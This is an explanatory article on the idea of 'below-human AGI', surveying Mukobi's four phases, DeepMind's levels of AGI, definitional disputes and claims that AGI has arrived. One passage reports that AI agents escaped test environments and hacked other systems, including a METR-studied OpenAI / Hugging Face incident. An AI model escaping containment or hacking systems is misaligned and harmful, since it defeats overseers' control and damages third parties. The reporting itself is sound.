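# Below-human artificial general intelligence: whether current AI systems fit the description

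## What "below-human AGI" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks, unlike a program built for one job such as playing chess. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how well the AI must perform. "Below-human AGI" refers to a supposed stage on the way, in which a system has the range but tends to perform worse than people on average. The label dates from 2024, when its author had ChatGPT and similar systems in mind. Some people were already calling those systems AGI without any qualifier, and AI has changed a great deal since, so it is far from obvious that the label suits the systems of late 2026.

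Those systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve problems. A chatbot lets people converse with an LLM. An agent is a model set up to take many steps on its own, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. The model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions, so an agent's results depend on both the model and the harness. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

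### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), where Mark Gubrud warned that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could set off an unstable arms race. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, quotes his definition in its overview *AGI*: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind.

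The term spread by another route. According to Ben Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?* (2011), he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI in about 2002 and needed a better title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors rejected "strong AI", partly because it would have implied that every existing system was "weak", and partly because philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel conceded that "general" was also a problem, since any real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

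Computer scientists adopted the term AGI because they thought their field had narrowed to single tasks, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American in 2024 (*In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*). Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at everyone who was not pursuing the grand goal. Mitchell says that common definitions later dropped physical tasks, when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to fold laundry or turn doorknobs, and that AGI came to mean what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. This definition covers much less than Gubrud had in mind.

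### The four phases

The label "below-human AGI" comes from *Four Phases of AGI*, a post published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 5 August 2024 by Gabriel Mukobi, a researcher in technical AI governance and safety. Mukobi had noticed that people use "AGI" for everything from advanced chatbots to incomprehensibly superhuman machines, and then argue over claims about different things. The post splits the term into below-human, human-level, moderately superhuman and superintelligent AGI.

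Below-human systems are "generally capable across many tasks" but "tend to be below human level on average". Mukobi thought the LLMs of the time, and apps such as ChatGPT, were perhaps the clearest examples. They could translate between most popular languages, write clever poems and working programs, and keep people company. But Mukobi also wrote that autonomous agents could not yet solve long tasks, that language models were not very robust to people trying to make them fail, and that AI had not produced the large return on investment many had bet on.

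Human-level AGI begins when AI systems start "working" for important purposes, by which Mukobi meant doing a wide range, though not necessarily all, of the valuable tasks that people normally do. The systems don't need bodies, since remote workers already create plenty of value through a computer. AGI becomes moderately superhuman when people consistently find that they know of no human who could have done what the AI did. Mukobi's example was a system that regularly makes Einstein-level discoveries. The threshold for superintelligence depends on the balance of power between humanity and AI. In a global struggle, humanity would beat below-human systems and probably human-level ones, would have an even chance against moderately superhuman ones, and would lose to superintelligent ones.

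Mukobi attached rough dates and characteristic risks to the phases:

| Phase | Tentative dates | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Below-human | 2020 (release of GPT-3) to 2025 | Bias, false information, toxic output, help with misuse |
| Human-level | 2025 to 2028 | Job losses, dependence on AI workers, concentration of power, AI that automates AI development |
| Moderately superhuman | 2028 to 2035 | Loss of human control |
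| Superintelligent | 2035 onwards | AI that can overpower humanity, by means that are hard to predict |

Mukobi considered these dates one possible view, assuming that investment and development would continue at their 2024 pace without outside bottlenecks. By those dates, the below-human phase would end in 2025. One commenter expected even faster progress, with human-level AGI between 2025 and 2027 and moderately superhuman AGI four months to a year later.

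The phases are defined by different measures. Below-human AGI is defined by average performance, human-level AGI by usefulness, and the upper two phases by how astonishing the system is and who would win a fight. A system could therefore do a wide range of valuable work but perform below people on average across everything people do, which would make it fit the descriptions of both below-human and human-level AGI. Mukobi anticipated some of this, calling the phases blurry bands of unequal width and adding that a system in one band may have abilities that belong in another. For example, even in 2024, AI systems could recall more facts and process documents faster than any human.

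The three shortfalls also fit awkwardly with the definition they are meant to illustrate, because none of them is an average over tasks. Failure at long tasks is at least a comparison with what people can do. Mukobi gave no human baseline for robustness, and people fall for tricks too. Return on investment depends on prices, spending and how firms use a product, as well as on what the product can do. Together, the shortfalls are better evidence that AI had not yet started "working", and so had not reached the human-level phase, than that its average ability was low. The closest equivalent to Mukobi's category in the rival schemes, the "Emerging" level in Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, avoids this particular difficulty by naming a group of humans for comparison.

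### Matching risks to stages

Mukobi wrote for decision-makers without a technical background and meant the scheme to help them match safety measures to the dangers of each stage. Researchers on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics had long described most of the risks of the below-human phase, such as models repeating biases and falsehoods from their training data or producing toxic language. People can also misuse these models to run disinformation campaigns, commit personalised fraud or get information that helps in building weapons.

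The phases were also meant to explain disagreements, and they are a fair account of why people in AI policy misunderstand each other. Someone who expects progress to stall before the human level has good reason to focus on bias and limited misuse and worry little about catastrophe. Someone who expects it to stall just above that level may think lost jobs are the worst case. People who expect progress to continue until superintelligence conclude that humanity must solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

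The term "below-human AGI" is less reliable as a guide to precautions, because dangerous capabilities may appear earlier or later than a system's average ability would suggest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), warns that dangerous capabilities may come before AGI under any definition, and points to cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. It notes that several leading AI companies already tie their safety protocols to specific dangerous capabilities rather than to a general level of intelligence. By December 2026, according to Reuters, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. METR has investigated how agents behaved in one such case, the OpenAI / Hugging Face incident. Mukobi had listed the exploitation of security vulnerabilities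 among the dangers of moderately superhuman AGI, two phases above the chatbots of 2024.

### What "on average" leaves out

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that phrases like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leave at least three things unspecified: which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. "Below human level on average" also leaves these unspecified, along with how much each task counts toward the average.

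The first question is which tasks count. Mukobi restricts AGI to cognitive tasks, which excludes physical chores such as laundry. That still leaves a wide range, since what people ask of a chatbot in an afternoon is very different from what an accountant does in a year. Aguilera Briones observes that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the person making the claim usually picks it. An enthusiast can pick examination questions, while a sceptic can pick week-long errands that depend on remembering what happened days earlier.

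Someone must then decide how to weight each task. The weights could be equal, or based on the hours people spend on each task or the wages they earn from it, but Mukobi does not choose among these options. Any average also lets strengths in some areas offset weaknesses in others, so vast knowledge can compensate for a lack of memory.

The bar for AGI probably depends most on which humans the system is compared with. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many companies' definitions don't specify whether to compare a system with the best human at a task, a randomly chosen one, or the average of all humanity. Sarma and colleagues list one definition in common use that requires AI to do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and another that requires it to match or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Even "typical" needs more detail, such as how much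 training the person has had. Most people do not know the rules of chess, so a program can beat the median adult by making legal moves, but the same adult would be a more serious opponent after a month of lessons. The comparison also depends on the time, tools and number of attempts given to the machine and to the person.

To test how much such choices matter, Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim succeeded under one family and failed under three. It could not be judged under the fifth, which concerns the replacement of human labour, because there was too little evidence. One person designed the framework and did all the scoring, and no one has yet tested it independently, so the individual scores deserve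 little weight, but the disagreement among the families is clear without them.

### Three kinds of definition

Writers group these definitions in different ways. Aguilera Briones lists five families that measure something, and *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) lists four. But arguments about current AI mostly draw on three ideas of what AGI should be.

One reading is that AGI should match human cognition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It tests for abilities that such people commonly have, not for their combined expertise, and calls its subject "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". On this reading, a below-human system lacks some mental ability that educated adults commonly have, whatever else it can do. This approach can draw on psychologists' century of experience in building tests for people. But Aguilera Briones cautions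 that a test that works on people may not measure the same property in a machine.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some scope of tasks, taking into account what was built into it, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. Chollet includes these factors because skill alone can mislead. A system with unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited practice may perform superbly at any number of tasks and have almost no capacity to deal with a new one. Of two systems with the same starting knowledge and the same practice, the more intelligent is the one that has gained more skill. By this standard, a model could outscore every human on examinations and still be below-human because it needed far more practice. Chollet did not offer this definition as the only valid one.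 His own test, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that people find easy and that are hard to solve by memorisation. The usual complaint about it is that a system's score may reflect a knack for one kind of puzzle.

The third idea concerns work. OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has the advantage of measuring something that matters to nearly everyone. But it is vague about which work counts and how much of it is "most", as Sarma and colleagues remark. A machine may also replace a worker because it is cheap, even if it is nothing like the worker's mind. Some definitions drop ability altogether. METR cites versions that set the threshold at $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. Mukobi's human-level phase belongs in this group, as do two of the three shortfalls,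 long tasks and return on investment.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults all three approaches because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and paid work covers only some of the things there are to do. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, "artificial or natural". If that is right, a system can still be below human level at particular tasks, but the word "general" adds nothing to the term "below-human AGI".

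Rival labels have the same ambiguities. On the forecasting site Metaculus, "weak AGI" means a system that meets a fixed list of criteria. On LessWrong, it can mean a system that reasons at human level but may lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning. "Baby AGI" is a more modest term for a system whose ability to solve new problems is well within the human range, even if below average. Someone could accept that a model is a baby AGI but deny that it is below-human AGI because its average performance across many tasks is high.

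### Human level as a landmark

A commenter on Mukobi's post objected that "human level" is a useful idea only when AI is far from it. Two miles from home, the commenter wrote, "towards my house" is a clear direction, but inside the house it no longer helps anyone find their way. Similarly, people could treat human ability as a single point when AI was far from it, but as AI gets closer, they need to consider working memory, knowledge, planning, creativity and learning separately.

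Another commenter accepted the point but tried to keep the phases by basing them only on "world optimization power", a system's overall effect on the world. Working memory would then matter only so far as it changed the results, and no one would have to decide how much weight to give memory relative to planning. But the commenter admitted that good measures of such power do not exist. A system's effect on the world also depends heavily on what its owners let it access, so the same model would rank lower in a sealed test than with a bank account and a browser.

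*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either is an AGI or is not, "with nothing in-between", and that a true AGI works in a qualitatively different way from anything before it. If so, below-human AGI would be close to a contradiction, and ChatGPT would not be an AGI, even though it is good at many tasks.

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* replaces the threshold with a continuous scale based on time. A system is a "t-AGI" if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do them. A one-second AGI has to beat most experts at quick trivia, recognising objects and judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a one-minute AGI has to do so at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage. The definition specifies which humans to compare against and how long they get, but not which tasks make up "most". It also allows a system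 to outperform experts who have a minute for each task but fall short of experts who have a month.

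## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

In 2023 eight researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for rating AI systems by comparing them with people. They included Shane Legg, the co-founder who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) sets out the scale's five levels, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman", and places ChatGPT at Emerging, the nearest equivalent of Mukobi's below-human AGI.

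### Six principles

The authors began with nine earlier definitions and asked what was useful in each. They thought Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, mainly showed how easy people are to fool. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had proposed five tasks, including understanding a novel and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The authors thought that failing some of these might rule a system out as an AGI, but that passing all five might not be enough to qualify it. Mustafa Suleyman, another DeepMind co-founder, had suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1 million within months. The authors liked the task's complexity but worried about rewarding a machine for profit alone.

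They drew six principles from these. A definition should concern a system's abilities rather than its inner workings, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. It should cover both how many kinds of task a system can do (generality) and how well it does them (performance). It should not require physical tasks, but it should include "metacognitive" ones, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A system should qualify once it has shown that it can do the tasks, even if legal or ethical objections prevent its use. The tasks should resemble ones people value in real life, even if those are harder to score. The definition should set out stages on the path to AGI, as the levels of driving automation do for self-driving cars.

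A poor return on investment, one of Mukobi's three shortfalls, cannot lower a system's level, because the fourth principle is to assess potential rather than deployment.

### The scale

A narrow system handles one clearly defined task or set of tasks. A general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The authors rate both kinds against the same groups of people:

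| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best LLMs at short essays and simple coding | None yet |
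| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly (spelling and grammar), Imagen and DALL-E 2 (images) | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso, renamed Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), AlphaZero and Stockfish (board games) | Artificial superintelligence; none yet |

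Morris and colleagues also placed other people's definitions of AGI on their scale. They thought Competent AGI best matched many of them, including Legg's own, while OpenAI's definition, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was closer to Exceptional AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues placed that claim at the Emerging level. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using thresholds three levels apart.

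### Why ChatGPT counted as emerging

A general system's level depends on how well it performs on most tasks. To be a Competent AGI, it must match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, though it may do far better on some. "Levels of AGI" rated ChatGPT and its rivals, as of September 2023, as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and those that require factual accuracy. It therefore listed these models both as Competent narrow AI for the essays and code and as Emerging AGI overall.

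"Levels of AGI" doesn't specify how many tasks count as "most". It suggests at one point that passing the majority of a suitable benchmark would be enough. Elsewhere it says the required share is likely to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. It also says that, to show a system has not reached a level, a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. A model that matched skilled adults on 70% of tasks would be a Competent AGI by the first standard but would fail the other two. The choice of standard matters a great deal for systems that are far above human level in some areas and far below it in others.

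The rating of ChatGPT is also old. A revision of September 2025 renamed the fourth level but kept the original examples and the assessment dated September 2023, so it doesn't rate the models of 2025. Results in mathematics and programming, at least, no longer support an Emerging rating. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper co-written by Legg, lists what AI systems have done since. One constructed a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Another translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. An unskilled human could do neither. But under the rule, a rating depends on performance across most tasks, so results in two fields can't settle it.

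### Skilled adults or all adults

Emerging AGI is by definition at least as good as an unskilled human, so it is below human level only when compared with people who have the relevant skill. The authors use skilled people as the comparison for every level from Competent to Exceptional. For example, they would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. By this standard, "Emerging AGI" and "below-human AGI" mean nearly the same thing. METR similarly describes Emerging AGI as broad but below the median skilled human in most domains.

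The rating of DALL-E 2, an image generator made by OpenAI, depends heavily on the comparison group. Morris and colleagues rated it Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. But most people can't draw well, and the paper's own rule excludes them from the comparison. In the same passage, Morris and colleagues mention that DALL-E 2 drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text, errors that few working illustrators would make.

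Suppose 50 of every 1,000 adults can draw to a professional standard, and the system beats all 950 of the others but only 10 of the 50. It then beats 960 of the 1,000, which puts it at the 96th percentile of all adults and rates it Expert. Among the 50 who can draw to that standard, it is at the 20th percentile, which is below Competent. The gap is widest for rare skills. Nearly all adults in a rich country can read, so for reading the choice of comparison group hardly matters.

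A system's level in practice also depends on its user. "Levels of AGI" suggests that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write prompts that got the best results from it. Some people were skilled enough to sell their prompts online.

Even with skilled adults as the comparison group, Emerging AGI and below-human AGI differ, because Mukobi averages performance across tasks, while Morris and colleagues look at performance on most tasks. Across ten equally important tasks, a system at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on four and the 40th on the other six has an average percentile of about 64, which is above human level, but it is only Emerging. A system at the 55th percentile on six tasks and the 10th on four averages 37, which is below human level, but it counts as Competent if a bare majority of tasks is enough.

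If "below-human" means worse than an unskilled human, the scale also has no level for below-human AGI, since the only level under Emerging is "No AI". The Emerging level is very wide. In law, for example, it runs from the abilities of someone who has never studied the subject to those of a lawyer slightly below the median, who would be much more useful to a client.

### A scale without a test

The main criticism of the levels is that they come without an agreed set of tasks, so nobody can calculate the percentiles. Morris and colleagues acknowledged this and left open which tasks to include, what share a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be required. They called the ratings in their table approximate.

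"Levels of AGI" proposes a "living benchmark" with a procedure for inventing and agreeing on new tasks, because no one can list everything a sufficiently general system might do. The benchmark would include open-ended and interactive tasks that people might have to judge. Once a system had passed most of the benchmark, including tasks that testers had added, any remaining failures would probably be too unusual to matter in practice.

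A living benchmark would make it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but it would also make ratings difficult to compare over time. If testers keep adding whatever the newest model gets wrong, the standard for Competent AGI will rise every year, and a system could lose its rating without getting worse. Rival companies would also have to accept someone's decisions about which tasks to include.

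According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to measure agents, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised DeepMind's scale in 2025 for treating systems as either narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality instead. Finer grades would separate a model that matches skilled adults on 55% of tasks from one that matches them on 95%.

### From levels to profiles

In March 2026 Google DeepMind proposed a way to build the missing test. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris and Legg, divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Each system would receive a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms on each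 faculty, whereas *A Definition of AGI* combines its ten abilities into a single score.

They also changed the comparison group, which would now be a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the United States). For a task like programming, this sets a much lower bar than a comparison with skilled adults, since most people with a high-school degree can't program. The new approach is stricter in another respect, because a system that scores below the median person on even one faculty has a significant weakness, however well it does on the other nine.

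Burnell and colleagues propose testing the whole system, including its tools, and giving the human participants the same tools. They admit the awkward result that a model seems to become more intelligent when someone builds a better harness for it, as if a person became more intelligent when given a calculator.

So far this is a plan for measurement, and the profiles in the paper are of three hypothetical systems. The paper reports large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests are public, so models may have been trained on the answers. In a blog post, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a hackathon to build the missing tests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions.

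There are a few real numbers in Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, who treat a system's AGI level as the "floor" of its general ability, above which its strengths rise as spikes. They compared two Google models with people on a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, and expressed the results in standard deviations from the human average:

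| Model | Mathematics (AIME 2025) | Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above | 1.02 below | 0.49 above |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 1.38 above |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score across the two tasks was above human level, but its score on the weaker task, visual puzzles, was below it. The mathematics comparison was also harder because the humans were contest entrants, whom the authors count as experts. Two tasks are far too few to rate a general system, and the authors meant the figures only to illustrate their method. The next generation of the model no longer had the weakness at visual puzzles, so any list of shortfalls more than a few months old may be out of date.

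### Legg's "Minimal AGI"

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind now describe the remaining problem as one of breadth, writing that current models are "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". In 2023 the complaint about chatbots was that they were broad but unreliable. The two descriptions are compatible because generality on this scale means the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A chatbot can match an unskilled person on a wide range of tasks but a median professional on only a narrow range. Genewein and colleagues also relax the standard slightly. They use AGI to mean Competent AGI, but they place it at roughly the median of today's individuals and do not mention skilled adults.

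Legg uses a similar threshold in his forecasts. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports an interview in which he described minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected full AGI three to six years later, which would cover the whole range of human cognition, including rare achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies.

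Legg's predicted date for AGI has barely changed since 2011. That year he gave AGI a 50-50 chance by 2028 on his blog, and he repeated the forecast in 2023, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved In 5 Years*. Digg reported that on 25 November 2026 he put the chance of Minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%.

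His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. His standard for AGI is higher, as he wants human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has proposed an "Einstein Test" of whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. If this standard is close to Legg's full AGI, Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two, although his forecast sounds more cautious.

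Legg's forecast implies that Minimal AGI did not yet exist in November 2026, although some people say that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is AGI. By his definition, present systems must still fail at some cognitive tasks that most people can do, and his forecast implies about a one-in-three chance that this will still be true at the end of 2027. A system could fail at those tasks and still beat most people at most others, so the forecast does not show that present systems are below human level on average, which Mukobi's label requires.

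## The argument that AGI is already here

Legg forecasts that even Minimal AGI is still to come, but some researchers think AGI arrived years ago. They argue that a single system has general intelligence if it can discuss almost any subject and carry out tasks nobody trained it for, even if it has many faults. If they are right, current systems are AGI, and the only open question is whether they are below human level.

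### From "sparks" to "already here"

Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early version of the claim about GPT-4. They tested the model extensively while it was still in development, according to Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers*. Their 2023 paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", called it "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of an AGI system. Marcus, in *The Sparks of AGI?*, objected that this was so open to interpretation that a calculator might qualify too. Siemens, in *Has GPT-4 really passed the startling threshold of human-level artificial intelligence?*, was milder. He accepted that AI outperformed people at many separate tasks, but said that training in one area, such as detecting cancer in medical images, did not carry over to others. This was true of image classifiers, but GPT-4 drew attention because it could do many things without separate training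 for each. "Sparks" is now mainly of historical interest, since newer models have replaced GPT-4 and the paper itself described GPT-4 as incomplete.

In October 2023, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued with little hedging in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in the magazine Noema, that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. They cited the models' ability to handle any topic that people had written about online and to do many tasks, such as summarising, translating, telling stories and dealing with customers. They added that the models could work in several modalities, usually text and images but sometimes sound, video or a robot's sensors. The models could also converse in dozens of languages, they wrote, and even translate between pairs for which the training data held no example translations.

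The fifth way, "instructability", matters most to the argument. A user can describe a new task in a prompt, perhaps with a few examples, and the model will attempt it. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's example of a task that needs only a description is a request for "equiantonyms", their invented word for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters. Earlier systems could do only what their engineers had planned for, but a model that learns from the prompt can attempt any task a user can put into words, including tasks that weren't in its training data.

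They compared these models to ENIAC, a computer completed in 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it with loops and conditional instructions, which made it general-purpose in a way its predecessors were not. Later computers were far better but no more general. The comparison works well for generality but doesn't address whether the models are at human level. A computer can be called general-purpose without being compared to a person, whereas many definitions of AGI require that comparison.

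Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admitted that the models invented citations and made simple mistakes in arithmetic. But people have many of the same flaws, and the two men thought a system with none would be a superintelligence. They suggested four reasons why people were reluctant to accept that AGI had arrived. One was distrust of the tests, which they considered partly healthy. Developers may tune a model to the kind of question on a law exam, so a pass is weaker evidence of wider ability than a human candidate's would be. The others were commitment to rival theories of AI, the wish to keep something special for humans, and fear of the economic consequences, though a critic who is afraid of losing work to AI can still be right about what it can't do. Downes, who writes about learning and technology, thought that only the doubt about tests was a good objection and that the other three were straw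 men, although he agreed that most complaints about AI at the time fell under them.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's boldest claim was that the models performed competently at nearly any information task that people can do, as long as the task can be stated in words and the result measured. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis called this obviously false in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023). The models of the time could not reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess, and both men doubted that the models could competently read a whole book or cross-examine a hostile witness. Marcus and Davis accused Agüera y Arcas and Norvig of lowering the bar for AGI, and reported that Legg agreed.

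Multiplication is a poor counterexample now that models can use other software to do it. Marcus and Davis also made an argument that doesn't depend on what models could do at the time. The World Wide Web was built for sharing scientific papers and turned out to be useful for shopping, but it isn't an AGI, so being useful beyond its original purpose isn't enough to make a system one. That is true, but someone had to program the online shop, while an LLM needs only a description of the task. This difference is what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant by generality.

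### Does language open every other task?

By 2026 Agüera y Arcas had a fuller explanation of why chatbots should be general. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that he suggested language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. LLMs train on one narrow task, predicting the next word, but doing that well takes more than grammar. For example, information about what heat does to eggs helps in predicting the next word of a recipe. Because the training text covers so much, users can make an open-ended range of requests. Where a model is weak, it can call on other programs.

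In people, language and reasoning can be separated. Brain damage can take away someone's ability to speak or understand words and leave them able to play chess, do mathematics and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs have no such clean separation. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab, he goes further and describes intelligence as prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. By that definition, LLMs have real intelligence rather than an imitation of it.

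Psychologists disagree about how much a system can get from language. Lupyan (2026) argues in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* that languages contain abstractions developed over generations, so a sufficiently powerful learner, whether a brain or a machine, gets a compressed model of the world by learning one. This view supports the argument that AGI is already here. Tenenbaum (2026) argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that there is far more to intelligence than language, and cites young children as evidence.

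A small test suggests that models may not learn some basic things from language alone. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a commenter described asking models to draw a possum and label some of its body parts. The possum was usually fine, but the labels pointed to roughly random places, such as "ear" on a foot. Few people write down how to find an animal's ear, because every child knows. Another commenter, who works on computer vision, thought the problem came from how developers had attached image processing to language models, and expected it to disappear within one to three years. Even if this is an engineering problem, fixing it would take better training on images, which weakens the idea that language was enough.

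Even if language isn't the whole of intelligence, though, it has plainly made a very wide range of tasks possible, and the claim of generality requires only that. Whether the system does those tasks as well as people do is a separate question.

### The argument from fair comparison

The most careful version of the claim appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in the comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". Four academics at UC San Diego wrote it: philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy.

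They begin with a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then refine this to "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in those domains. To decide how much is sufficient, they start from the clear cases of people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it. They admit that any exact threshold in between is arbitrary.

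The four argue mainly that we should judge machines by the same standards as people. Chen told Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the university, that people wrongly expect an AGI to know everything and solve every problem, which no individual human can do. Nobody has mastered every field, everyone makes mistakes, and hardly anyone makes a revolutionary scientific discovery, but we don't conclude that most people lack general intelligence. We also judge people by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads to check that they understand. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

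They sort the evidence into three tiers. At the lowest, the Turing-test level, a system has basic literacy and can hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and shows competent practical and creative reasoning. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary discoveries. They think that leading LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

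The comment also answers a long list of objections. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, and the discussion below it quote several of the answers:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LLMs make things up | People have false memories and biases, and state them with confidence |
| They have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech; people would call a disembodied alien on the radio intelligent |
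| They start nothing by themselves | The Oracle of Delphi, if it always answered correctly, would be intelligent even though it spoke only when asked |
| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| They know only words | Language captures and compresses a great deal of knowledge about reality |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level plays as well as one who took a year |

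Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, pointed out that the four define general intelligence by what humans can do, yet dismiss the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. They could avoid the inconsistency by restricting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Google DeepMind does on its scale. Their answer to the objection about autonomy is weaker. Will Conner, another commenter, noted that general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapting while pursuing them. The Oracle example shows that something can be intelligent without doing this, but not that it can be *generally* intelligent.

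### What the Turing test measured

Evidence for the lowest tier includes an experiment by two other researchers at UC San Diego. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) describe running what they regard as the standard form of Turing's imitation game. (This is Benjamin Bergen, a cognitive scientist, not Leon Bergen.) An interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once, one human and one machine, on a split screen. After at most five minutes, the interrogator had to decide which was the human. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited for the study through the website Prolific. Each took part in eight rounds, and the analysis covers 1,023 games.

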